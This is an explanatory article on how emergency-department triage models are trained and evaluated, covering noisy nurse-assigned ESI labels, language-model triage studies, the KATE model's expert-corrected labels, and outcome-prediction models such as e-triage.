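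Physicians have begun checking the nurses' levels in the test set, and they agreed with 74% of the first 100. If the physicians are right, a perfect triage model would score about 74% on this test, which is also what the trained model scored. The matching scores don't show that the model triages as well as the physicians, because if both agree with the nurses on 74% of the same patients, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 48% to 100% of them. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on nurses' levels may reproduce existing practice, and they plan to build a benchmark based on outcomes and resource use.

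### Language models graded on levels they did not learn

Researchers also use recorded levels to grade general-purpose language models that were not trained to predict them. For example, *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (2025) compares models' answers with the levels in MIMIC-IV-ED for two hypothetical users, a member of the public who enters only symptoms and a clinician who also has the first clinical data. Researchers have no particular reason to expect these models to assign levels the way nurses in one Boston hospital did, so a low score may reflect bad triage by the model, wrong levels from the nurses, or both.

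*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of cases with labels of different quality. The teaching cases in the ESI handbook have definite answers. For a set of Korean emergency visits, three experts assigned levels in hindsight on a similar five-level scale. The visits from MIMIC-IV-ED have only the nurses' original levels. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for a language model under four conditions.

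| Cases and labels | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | With 40 examples | With 40 similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook cases, definite answers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Korean visits, experts' levels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Boston visits, nurses' levels | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The model did almost as badly against the Korean experts as against the Boston nurses, so wrong labels are probably not the main reason it did much worse on the hospital cases than on the handbook cases. The handbook cases are clearer and more detailed than real triage notes, and they may have been in the model's training data.

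Asking the model to reason step by step substantially lowered its score only on the nurses' levels. Lee and colleagues suggest that faulty labels may be part of the reason, since a model that follows the rules more carefully will disagree more often with nurses who did not. But the Boston records also contain the least information, and long reasoning from a few facts can go wrong even when the labels are correct, so the scores fit either explanation.

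Showing the model 40 similar past visits, each with its recorded level, raised kappa on the Boston visits from 0.56 to 0.65. This method imitates nurses without training the model, and it has the same weakness as training because the examples include any errors the nurses shared. But the examples also improved agreement with the Korean experts' levels, so the model was probably learning more than the nurses' mistakes.

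### Triage from a growing conversation

A finished triage record contains only what the nurse thought worth asking and writing down, so part of the nurse's work is already done for a model that reads it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with and without that help. Given the full records of 425 Boston visits, spread about evenly over the five levels, the models reached kappas of 0.59 to 0.70 against the recorded levels. The models were then given simulated conversations between nurse and patient and asked for a level at five points, starting after the first four turns. Kappa fell to between 0.31 and 0.50, and it was no better at the end of the conversation than at the beginning.

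Deleting the opening turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, lowered the models' scores, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could examine, the probability of the recorded level fell as the conversation went on. In one model, the geometric mean of that probability fell from about 8% to about 2%.

The six models also agreed with one another much more than with the recorded levels. This could mean that the models shared an error, or that they were right and the nurses were wrong. To find out, Srirag and colleagues gave 50 of the conversations to two physicians and a nurse. Both clinicians and models could choose when to assign a level, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' kappas against the recorded levels were 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model's was 0.30, so noise in the recorded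 levels cannot explain the models' poor scores on these conversations. However, a language model had generated the conversations from cases with known levels, so they may contain clearer clues than real ones.

Kappa depends on the mix of patients, so the clinicians' scores don't necessarily conflict with the 74% agreement at the children's hospital. Suppose two raters differ by one level on 25 of 100 patients and agree on the rest. Kappa is 0.94 if both use the five levels equally often, but 0.71 if both use them in the proportions found at Kaiser Permanente, where three in five patients are at level 3.

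Zhu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, from summer 2026, on their completed interviews. Claude Fable 5 reached a kappa of 0.52 and GPT-5.6 0.40. They gave a less urgent level than the nurse in 41% and 37% of cases, respectively. Some of those disagreements are presumably nurses' errors, but that is much less likely when a model gives level 4 or 5 to someone a nurse put at level 1 or 2. These large disagreements are therefore better evidence of a model's mistakes than the overall rate. Most of the models with enough such cases to compare were at least as confident in these severe errors as in their correct answers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were less confident when severely wrong, which could help a department decide which cases a person should check.

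### Asking which of two patients is sicker

Comparing patients in pairs reduces the effect of noisy labels if the two patients differ enough in acuity. In an early study of this kind, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave GPT-4 the symptoms of two patients with different ESI levels and asked which patient was more seriously ill. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024), the university's account of the work, reports that the model chose correctly in 89% of 10,000 pairs. In a subset of 500 pairs, the model scored 88% and a physician 86%. Guessing would give 50%, and some pairs were easy, such as a stroke and a broken wrist. Lee and colleagues also point out that the model worked from clinical notes that staff had written after the fact.

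Pairs of children have proved harder to rank. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) found, using 228,104 visits, that GPT-5-mini identified the more urgent child 73% of the time. The model did better when the two levels were further apart. Closer pairs are harder to judge, and their labels are also less reliable. Two children recorded at levels 2 and 3 may both belong at level 3, in which case the "correct" answer depends on who happened to triage them.

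Another approach uses no labels and measures whether a model's judgments are consistent. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models compare pairs drawn from 500 Boston patients, and combined the answers into a ranking. Such a ranking could in principle order the many patients at level 3, whom the levels don't distinguish. The researchers then counted the contradictions in which a model put patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Random answers would produce a contradiction in a quarter of all groups of three patients, while the models produced one in roughly 2.5% to 4.5%.

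Nurses' errors cannot affect this measure, but it doesn't show whether a ranking is right. A model that always ranked patients with chest pain last could get a perfect score. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a judge's consistent bias, and a model would learn such a bias from nurses who share it.

### The case for copying nurses

Recorded levels still have advantages as a training target, because nurses assign them at almost every visit at no extra cost and a larger training set helps. In Aljohani and colleagues' study, the model's levels differed from the nurses' in 42% of test cases after training on 2,000 visits, 36% after 10,000, and 26% after roughly 70,000 to 80,000. When trained only on 245 handbook cases, the model rated 37% of the children as more urgent than the nurses had. This is not a fair test of the two kinds of label because the handbook set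 was far smaller, but no one is likely to write 100,000 teaching cases.

A model that outputs ESI levels also fits into staff's existing work. They already know what a level 2 calls for and which patients go to the fast track, and a nurse who disagrees with the model can immediately name a different level. Staff would need new thresholds and habits to use a score for the risk of needing intensive care.

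The strongest argument for training on nurses' levels is that they contain clinical knowledge nobody has written down as rules. The nurse saw the patient, and the model can recover a little of what the nurse saw if it correlates with something in the record. For example, patients whose notes say that a relative found them "not themselves" may tend to look ill, and a model can learn to rate them as more urgent without any record of how they looked. A model trained on thousands of such decisions works somewhat like a poll of the department's nurses, which could help a new nurse working alone at night.

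A model trained on nurses' levels is least useful where most nurses are wrong. If nurses usually underestimate the acuity of patients with a particular kind of record, the model will too, and its prediction will give the nurse at the desk no reason to reconsider.

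## Does it help to have experts correct the levels first?

A developer who suspects that nurses make some of the same errors can ask experts to correct the levels before training. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues made the first detailed attempt in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020). Their model, KATE, assigned the same level as an expert panel for 75.9% of test patients, compared with 59.8% for the nurses who had triaged them. Correcting the levels helped, but it accounts for less than a third of KATE's lead over the nurses.

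### How KATE's makers corrected the levels

The company Mednition built KATE from the records of 166,175 visits in 2015 and 2016 to two US hospitals, a community hospital in the West and a trauma center in the Midwest. Removing infants and records with too much missing information left 147,052 visits. Software picked medical terms out of the nurses' notes, so that "chest pain" and "denies chest pain" became separate inputs. The other inputs included age, vital signs and flags for high-risk conditions listed in the ESI handbook, and none of the information came from after triage. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of earlier trees.

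A panel of three experts, an emergency nurse with a doctorate and two emergency physicians, then corrected some of the levels. The panel reviewed records on which KATE and the nurse disagreed. To get a prediction for every visit, the researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted the nurses' levels in each part with a version of KATE trained on the other four. At least one expert read each of 19,652 records, about 13% of the total, and the panel changed the level in 11,682 (59%).

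Two-thirds of the experts' changes moved patients either from level 3 up to level 2 (4,991) or from level 4 down to level 5 (2,705).

For the test, the researchers drew 800 records at random and hid the nurses' levels. Three clinicians rated each record independently, using only the information from triage. When they disagreed, they discussed the case with the handbook and either agreed on a level or dropped the record. That left 729 records with an agreed expert level.

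### What the corrections added

Ivanov and colleagues report that corrected levels improved KATE's accuracy by 6.75% overall and by 17.13% at level 2. Those are relative improvements. Accuracy rose 4.8 percentage points overall, from 71.1% to 75.9%, and 11.7 points at level 2, from 68.3% to 80.0%. The table shows how often each rater matched the panel's agreed level.

| Panel's level | Test records | Nurses | KATE, uncorrected levels | KATE, corrected levels | Single experts, average |
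|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 145 | 41.4% | 68.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 277 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 210 | 67.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 92 | 22.8% | 33.7% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| All | 729 | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.9% | 75.3% |

The experts' corrections gave KATE 35 more right answers. Of these, 17 were at level 2 and 15 at level 5, the two levels into which the experts had moved the most patients.

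The version of KATE trained only on nurses' uncorrected levels matched the panel on 99 of the 145 level-2 patients, while the nurses matched it on 60. KATE was therefore right in at least 39 cases where the triage nurse was wrong. As the previous section explains, we would expect this if many of the nurses' errors were random. This version already had about 70% of the lead over the nurses that KATE had after training on corrected levels, both overall and at level 2.

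### The errors that the review could miss

Having experts review only the cases where the model and the nurses disagree saves time, but it tends to miss the errors that nurses share. In the earlier example, nurses put 58 of 100 level-2 patients at level 3. A model trained on those levels predicts level 3 for all 100, so it disagrees with the nurses only about the 42 patients they rated correctly. The experts would confirm those 42 levels and never see the 58 mistakes. If the nurses had instead put 58 at level 2 and 42 at level 3, the model would predict level 2 for all 100 and the review would find every mistake, but the model's predictions would already be correct without the review.

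Real corrections have a wider effect than this, because a model learns from similar records together, so correcting one changes its predictions for others. KATE's gain at level 2 suggests that this happened. Still, most of the wrong levels probably stayed in the training data. If nurses were wrong about 40% of all 147,052 visits, as they were in the test sample, they assigned about 59,000 wrong levels, and the experts changed fewer than 12,000.

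The 59% is the share of nurses' levels that experts changed among records where a model had already disagreed with the nurse. Those records contain more mistakes than a random sample would, so 59% is not nurses' overall error rate.

### A panel that grades its own pupil

Ivanov and colleagues use the name "study clinical team" for both the people who corrected the training records and the people who settled the test answers. Both groups had three members, so they were almost certainly the same people. The researchers kept the test records out of training, so KATE could not memorize the answers, but it could still learn the panel's habits and get credit for them on the test.

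Among 35 test patients with a markedly fast heart rate, KATE agreed with the panel on 34, while the nurses agreed with it on 13. Some of those nurses surely missed a danger sign, but the handbook lets nurses leave such a patient's level unchanged. If the panel nearly always chose the more urgent level, KATE could have learned that preference from heart rate alone, and nurses who had used their discretion would count as wrong. A second panel that had no part in the training could have shown how much of the 4.8-point gain came from better triage and how much from imitating the first panel.

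The comparison with single experts has a similar flaw. The three experts individually matched the agreed level on 77.6%, 76.8% and 71.5% of records, and KATE's 75.9% did not differ significantly from any of their scores. But the experts had helped to set the agreed level, and any level all three initially chose was correct by definition, so they would probably score lower against levels set by other people.

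Those scores also show how uncertain an expert's level is. Assuming the final level always matched at least one expert's first choice, the three experts must have initially disagreed on more than a third of the records. At level 5, a single expert matched the panel's final level only about half the time. Yet in the training data, one expert's reading could be enough to change a level, and almost a quarter of the corrections were from level 4 to level 5.

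The 71 dropped records don't account for KATE's lead over the nurses. The panel could not agree on 19 of them, and it set aside most of the others because the nurse had written too little or the entries were faulty. Even if KATE had been wrong about all 71 and the nurses right about all of them, KATE would have scored 69% on the full 800 and the nurses 63%. But a triage desk has to assign levels to the hardest 9% of its patients too, so KATE's accuracy there would probably be somewhat below 75.9%.

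KATE's results for sick children are also weak. The test included 14 children at level 2. KATE and the nurses each identified 4 of them, while the individual experts identified between 8 and 12. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few critically ill children to assess the model properly. They also did not test KATE at any hospital that had not supplied training data. Its accuracy differed even between the two hospitals that had. It was 79.9% accurate in the West, where it beat all three experts, and 71.7% accurate in the Midwest, where two of the experts beat it by about nine points.

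Mednition carried out and paid for the study, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors. One author, Lisa Wolf, worked for the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA). Wolf later joined a Mednition analyst in a study that compared nurses' ratings with KATE's for more than 9,600 patients with heart failure or a heart attack. The ENA (2023) presented the later study as evidence that accurate triage improves care. When nurses are judged against KATE's levels, any of the panel's rating habits that KATE learned count as accurate.

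### Where the admitted patients ended up

Ivanov and colleagues also report hospital admissions, which do not depend on the panel's opinion. They do so even though they argue that outcomes miss dangers that treatment quickly reverses, such as anaphylaxis. The test set included 86 patients who were admitted and 613 who went home.

| Levels from | Admitted patients at level 1 or 2 | Discharged patients at level 1 or 2 | Admissions as a share of both |
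|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 31 (36%) | 51 (8%) | 38% |
| Panel | 53 (62%) | 89 (15%) | 37% |
| KATE | 52 (60%) | 82 (13%) | 39% |

The panel and KATE put many more of the admitted patients at the top two levels, partly because they used those levels more freely. Moving patients up at random would also have raised the first column, but it would have lowered the last column, which barely changed. The panel put 60 more patients at levels 1 and 2 than the nurses did, and 22 more of the patients at those levels were admitted, which is 37% of the increase. By comparison, only 9% of all the patients whom nurses had left at levels 3 to 5 were admitted.

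The experts read the same notes and found a group of patients whom the nurses had underrated and who were about as likely to be admitted as the nurses' level-2 patients. KATE flagged a group of similar size. Admission is at best a rough sign of urgency, but this result is better evidence for the expert levels than any agreement score in the study. The drawback is that KATE's levels would have given priority to 31 more of the discharged patients than the nurses' levels would have.

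### Physicians as the reference standard

Several newer studies grade language models against physicians' levels, though the physicians' task varies a good deal from one study to the next.

In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), pediatricians at an Istanbul hospital saw 1,505 children and rated them within 15 to 30 minutes of arrival, before any test results and without knowing the nurse's level. ChatGPT-4o, which received only a short description and the vital signs, matched the pediatricians on 76.1% of the children (kappa 0.69). The nurses matched them on 53.1% (kappa 0.42), and Grok 3, another language model, on 47.0% (kappa 0.31). Grok 3 flagged 126 of the 129 children whom the pediatricians put at level 2, but the pediatricians had put most of the children it flagged at other levels. The nurses identified 48 of the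 129, or 37%, close to the 41% in the KATE study.

The Istanbul nurses also tended to make the same error. They gave level 4 to 58% of all the children, including 285 of the 451 whom the pediatricians put at level 3. A model trained on the nurses' levels would probably learn to default to level 4. Expert correction would help far more at a hospital like this than at one where nurses' mistakes are scattered, provided that the experts reviewed a random sample as well as the records where a model's level differed from the nurse's.

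Aygun and colleagues did not measure how well the pediatricians agreed with one another. If individual pediatricians vary as much as KATE's individual experts did, even a perfect model would disagree with the reference level fairly often, and 76% could be close to the best possible score.

In Thessaloniki, emergency physicians do the triage themselves. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels assigned by seven language models with those that 25 physicians had given to 39,375 patients. DeepSeek came closest, matching the physicians' level exactly for 59.4% of patients, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.467. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa (0.465) but matched exactly for only 43.6%. GPT-5 in its instant mode had the lowest kappa, 0.176. All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than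 the physicians had.

These scores are worse than ChatGPT-4o's in Istanbul, but the two studies used different kinds of reference levels. The Greek physicians assigned theirs at a busy triage desk and consulted a senior colleague only when unsure, so these count as recorded levels even though they came from doctors. The models also lacked vital signs for some patients, mostly those with minor complaints.

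*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), a study from Riyadh, compared ChatGPT with junior emergency physicians on the Canadian triage scale. The two agreed on 85.6% of about 140 patients. Consultants then reviewed 21 cases, nearly all of them disagreements. By the study's tables, they agreed with the physician in 13 and with ChatGPT in 9. These add up to 22 apparently because the physician and ChatGPT had agreed in one of the cases. The consultants also thought that 5 of the 10 patients whom the physicians had put at level 2 belonged at level 3, which is less urgent. But they reviewed almost none of the agreed cases, so they would have missed most of any patients whom the physicians and ChatGPT had both overrated in the same way, and KATE's training data has the same limitation.

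Checking a random sample avoids this problem with little work. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, had emergency physicians review 50 random cases from three Korean hospitals before using nurses' levels to grade language models. The physicians agreed with the nurses on 46 cases (kappa 0.79) and rated the other four as more urgent. That is far better than the nurses' 59.8% in the KATE study. But the sample was small and excluded the two most urgent levels, and nurses using the Korean scale do not have to count resources, so the task was probably easier. Experts also validated samples of the *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus*, a set of training cases drawn from the Boston records. A developer can use a sample to judge whether correcting every level is worth paying for, but the levels outside the sample stay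 uncorrected.

The most dramatic figures come from Lille, where Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026) used the consensus of three senior physicians both to train and to test their models. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* reports that the best model matched the consensus on 90.0% of 657 patients, while the nurses matched it on 30.3%. Neither number is reliable. The model was right about all of its training cases and about half of the validation cases. Training cases made up 80% of the data, so scoring all the cases together would give 90%. The study also lists the same number of patients at each level for the nurses as for the physicians. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree on 36% of patients, so 30% looks more like a fault in the data than a measure of the nurses' skill.

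The physicians' first ratings are more informative. The three physicians disagreed on 155 of the 657 cases, even though they all had the full transcript of the nurse's conversation with the patient, which is much more than a triage note.

### What a corrected level still lacks

Expert correction works best when a nurse's level clearly departs from the handbook, as when a nurse gives the woman with chest pressure a level 3 because no bed is free. A model trained on enough of these corrections will no longer learn to base acuity levels on bed availability.

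Experts who correct triage levels from written records can't recover what the nurse left out. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of written cases in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the plan for a study at seven Swiss hospitals. Trained experts will watch triage as it happens and record the correct level and the reason for any error. The observations are scheduled for October 2026 to June 2027, with final results expected in 2029. Live observation is too expensive for producing 100,000 training labels, but it could show how often experts change their minds once they can see the patient.

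Where experts disagree, forcing them to a consensus hides the uncertainty. *AcuityBench* (2026), a set of test cases on a four-level scale, keeps cases with wide disagreement in a separate "ambiguous" group. Five emergency physicians from a pool of 20 rated each newly annotated case, and they could choose a boundary between two levels if both were defensible. KATE's panel instead removed its 19 unresolved cases from the test, so KATE's score doesn't measure how it would behave with such patients. A larger pool also makes a model less likely to learn the preferences of three people, although physicians with similar training may share habits that a vote among them wouldn't expose.

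Sibilio and colleagues also distinguish human mistakes from mis-triage "by design", in which the nurse correctly follows rules that give a poor answer. Expert correction does not fix the second kind and may make it more consistent. For example, an expert who applies the danger thresholds strictly could overrule a nurse who was rightly worried by a slow heart rate. A Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, describes even a consensus of expert nurses as an imperfect proxy for acuity.

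KATE's expert panel spread patients more evenly over the scale than the nurses did, putting 38% of the test patients at level 3 compared with the nurses' 50%. But 277 patients were still at that level, and 28 of them were later admitted. Because all 277 have the same label, training on the corrected levels would not teach a model to rank those 28 ahead of the rest.

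## How do models that predict later outcomes work, and how well do they predict?

A model trained on outcomes can rank patients whom nurses and experts put at the same level. For example, it can learn to separate a level-3 patient with a 6% risk of needing intensive care from one with a 1% risk, which a model can't learn from triage levels. Models trained on outcomes usually predict later outcomes better than ESI levels do. Researchers often make the comparison in a way that favors the model, but much of its advantage remains when the model and the nurses prioritize the same number of patients.

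### How developers build an outcome model

Developers first choose which events to predict and the period in which they count. E-triage, a model from Johns Hopkins University, predicts three outcomes separately. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, define critical care as death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care, an emergency procedure as any surgery within 12 hours of arrival, and hospitalization as admission to the hospital or transfer to another one. Small choices in these definitions change which patients count. If someone arrives with a broken hip in the evening and has surgery the next afternoon, the surgery does not count as an emergency procedure. Death has no time limit, so a patient who dies after a month in hospital counts the same as one who dies on the first night.

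The developer then restricts the inputs to what the nurse has at the triage desk. E-triage uses the vital signs, the main complaint and the patient's active medical problems. Blood test results would improve its predictions on past visits, but a nurse would not have them yet. Even a record that a physician ordered a test can reveal that the physician was worried. Researchers call the use of such later information leakage, and it makes a model look better in a study than it would be in use.

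The model then estimates each patient's risk from the outcomes of similar past patients, without using the nurses' levels. E-triage does this with a random forest, which usually contains hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past visits into small groups of similar patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate was above 110. Each tree is built from a different random sample of visits, so the groups differ. Suppose a forest had only three trees, and they placed the 58-year-old woman with chest pressure in groups where 4 of 50, 2 of 40 and 3 of 60 patients needed critical care. The trees' estimates would be 8%, 5% and 5%, and the forest's estimate would be their average, 6%.

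### From three risks to one level

The last step is to convert the risks into triage levels. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later tool of this kind does this at three US emergency departments. The tool assigns levels 1 and 2 based on the risks of critical care and emergency surgery, and sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their risk of admission. The 15% cut-off for level 1 in this table is the one Hamilton and colleagues report for e-triage. The other cut-offs are hypothetical.

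| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Risk of critical care or of emergency surgery above 15% |
| 2 | Either of those risks above 5% |
| 3 | Neither above 5%, but risk of admission above 20% |
| 4 | Risk of admission from 5% to 20% |
| 5 | Risk of admission below 5% |

Suppose the model gives the woman with chest pressure a 6% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 35% risk of admission. She is level 2, because 6% is above the level-2 cut-off of 5%. If the department raises that cut-off to 8%, perhaps because it has too few beds for its level-2 patients, she becomes level 3 and may wait for hours, even though her estimated risks haven't changed.

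The levels also mean something different from the ESI's, though the numbers are the same. The student with the twisted ankle is level 4 on the ESI because of the X-ray. The model does not count resources, so it would assign the student level 5 at a 2% risk of admission.

Outcome data can be used to estimate a patient's risk, but someone has to choose the cut-off by judging how much worse it is to miss a patient who will need critical care than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the right cut-off is 1/(k + 1), by the same reasoning as for a cautious nurse. A cut-off of 15% therefore makes sense if a miss is about 6 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 5% if it is 19 times as bad.

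The cut-offs also depend on whether the predicted risks are accurate, and that accuracy can vary between hospitals. *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment* gives an example from Kenya. Smart Triage sorts children into emergency, priority and non-urgent groups, and its original cut-offs were risks of 40% and 8%. Researchers then adjusted the model using data from one county hospital, and the cut-offs became 13% and 2.6%. A child with a predicted risk of 20% would be "priority" in the original version but "emergency" in the adjusted one. The researchers re-estimated a single constant, which moves every child's risk in the same direction without changing the children's order, so the AUROC stays the same.

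### What e-triage found at level 3

E-triage started this line of research. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (Levin, Toerper and colleagues, 2018) tested the e-triage model on 172,726 past adult visits to an urban and a community emergency department. The model's AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, and it identified patients who had the predicted outcomes at least as well as the ESI did.

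Nurses had put more than 65% of the patients at level 3, and the researchers tested whether e-triage could find the sicker ones among them. To make the comparison fair, they had e-triage put as many patients at each level as the nurses had. It moved 14,326 patients from level 3 to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level-3 patients, and 45.4% were admitted, compared with 18.9%.

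If the 1.7% covers everyone at level 3, e-triage moved up roughly one in eight of these patients and identified a little under half of those who went on to need critical care or an emergency procedure. That is useful for a group that the ESI does not divide further. But about 15 of every 16 patients it moved up, more than 13,400 people, had neither outcome.

Matching also requires one patient to move down for each patient who moves up. To keep levels 1 and 2 the same size, e-triage must have moved at least 14,326 patients out of them. Hamilton and colleagues report that the patients it moved down were less likely to have the outcomes, which is reassuring, but this could also be true of patients like the man with the wasp sting.

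The developers had a commercial interest in the result. Johns Hopkins had applied for a patent and held a stake in Scott Levin's start-up. Levin and colleagues called for tests on new patients.

### Later models and what they predict

*Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) is one of two later studies that made the approach standard. It used 135,470 adult visits from a national survey of US hospitals to predict two outcomes. The first was direct admission to intensive care or death in hospital, which happened in 2.1% of visits. A neural network predicted this with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for ESI levels. For the second outcome, admission or transfer to another hospital, the AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.69.

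*Benchmarking Emergency Department Triage Prediction Models with Machine Learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turned the Boston database MIMIC-IV-ED into a public benchmark with 441,437 adult visits and a fixed test set. In predicting in-hospital death or admission to intensive care within 12 hours, a series of small decision trees reached 0.881, compared with 0.804 for ESI levels. A points score with only seven inputs reached 0.846, more than halfway from the ESI to the best models.

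Two 2026 studies focus on deterioration soon after arrival. In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026) explicitly aimed to predict deterioration rather than copy nurses' levels, using only information from the first hour. Their main outcome was death at any time during the hospital stay. The best model reached 0.809 with all of the first hour's data, including some blood tests and the nurse's level. The same method reached 0.750 with only vital signs and signs of impaired consciousness or breathing.

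These figures are a poor guide to performance in an ordinary waiting room. In the sample of 10,000 patients, 12.1% died and 45.1% went to intensive care within 24 hours, compared with about 1% and 6% in the Boston database as a whole. The fuller set of inputs includes a flag for readmission within 30 days. If that flag refers to the weeks after the visit, it indicates that the patient survived, so the 0.809 is too high.

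The choice of outcome also affects how good the results look. Solaiman and colleagues report average precision, which summarizes what share of the patients a model flags go on to have the outcome. Their model scored 0.815 for intensive care within 24 hours and 0.382 for death. Guessing would score about 0.451 for intensive care and 0.121 for death, because intensive care was much more common in the sample. Relative to guessing, the model did better at predicting death, scoring about 3.2 times as high, compared with 1.8 times for intensive care.

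*Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was stricter about timing. It included only patients at a hospital in Luzhou, China, who had not yet had a critical event when the nurse finished triage, typically 8 minutes after arrival, and its models used nothing recorded later. The models predicted whether a patient would have a critical event, such as intensive care, ventilation, cardiopulmonary resuscitation or death, within the next 72 hours, and 214 of the 1,842 patients did. Two kinds of boosted decision trees reached AUROCs of 0.831 and 0.833, barely better than the 0.821 of logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

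An AUROC above 0.8 still left many mistakes. On 553 patients whom Wu and colleagues had set aside, one of the models flagged 147. Of these, 42 had a critical event and 105 did not, and the model missed another 22 patients who did. To weigh these errors against each other, the researchers calculated the net benefit, which uses the same reasoning as the cut-off formula above. With a cut-off t, here 10.6%,

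net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / patients

The model's net benefit was (42 − 105 × 0.119)/553, or 0.053. A simpler model that used only the nurse's level and five vital signs had a net benefit of 0.047. The difference is equivalent to about six more true alarms per 1,000 patients, with no extra false ones.

The Luzhou study also included only patients who later entered observation or hospital care, about 4% of the adults triaged. Nurses don't know during triage who those patients will be, and the results may not hold for the other 96%.

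| Study | Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Model's AUROC | Triage level's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raita and colleagues | Direct intensive care or death in hospital | 2.1% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Xie and colleagues | Intensive care within 12 hours or death in hospital | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Death in hospital | 12.1% | 0.81 | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Critical event within 72 hours of triage | 11.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 (local scale) |

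*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of critical care or deterioration in adults and found an average AUROC of 0.874. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the models' AUROCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional triage. The reviewers caution that a higher AUROC does not show that a model is better at the cut-offs a department would use.

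### Is it fair to say that the model beats the ESI?

AHRQ, the federal agency that first maintained the ESI, describes it as sorting patients "on the basis of acuity and resource needs". Wuerz and Eitel did not design it to predict death, and *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, states that triage "is not intended to predict patient outcomes". Levels 3 to 5 mainly reflect expected resources, which helps explain why a model trained to predict intensive care does so better than the ESI does.

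This objection is weaker for levels 1 and 2, which the handbook links to danger. Hospitals also use the levels to decide who can wait, so it is reasonable to ask whether the patients who wait come to harm. The levels predict serious outcomes fairly well. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, tested how well the ESI predicted death in hospital or intensive care within 24 hours, using 418,025 visits from the Boston database. The AUROC was 0.818 for adults under 65 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over.

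Ties also lower the ESI's AUROC, by an amount that can be calculated from the number of patients and outcomes at each level. In the data of Raita and colleagues, 27% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC are ties, meaning both patients have the same ESI level. In the other pairs, the patient with the critical outcome had the more urgent level 82% of the time. In the Boston benchmark, 25% of the pairs are ties, and the ESI ranked 91% of the rest correctly. Much of the ESI's shortfall therefore comes from patients whom the scale does not separate. This is a weakness when a department has 20 level-3 patients waiting and one free bed, but it differs from ranking patients wrongly.

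Comparisons between a model and the ESI can also mislead when the two flag different numbers of patients. In the test data of Raita and colleagues, the neural network caught 80% of critical outcomes, while ESI levels 1 and 2 caught 50%. But the network flagged 10,298 patients and nurses put only 5,814 at those levels, and any method catches more outcomes if it flags more patients. Adding random level-3 patients to the ESI group until the two groups are the same size can correct for this. In the Boston data, ESI levels 1 and 2 flag more patients than the model does, so the correction is to keep all level-1 patients and only a random part of level 2.

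| Data | Patients given priority | Share of all patients | Share of critical outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| National survey | ESI levels 1 and 2 | 14% | 50% |
| National survey | Neural network's choice | 25% | 80% |
| National survey | ESI levels 1 and 2, plus some of level 3 | 25% | 59% |
| Boston | ESI levels 1 and 2 | 39% | 87% |
| Boston | Decision trees' choice | 24% | 80% |
| Boston | ESI level 1, plus some of level 2 | 24% | 63% |

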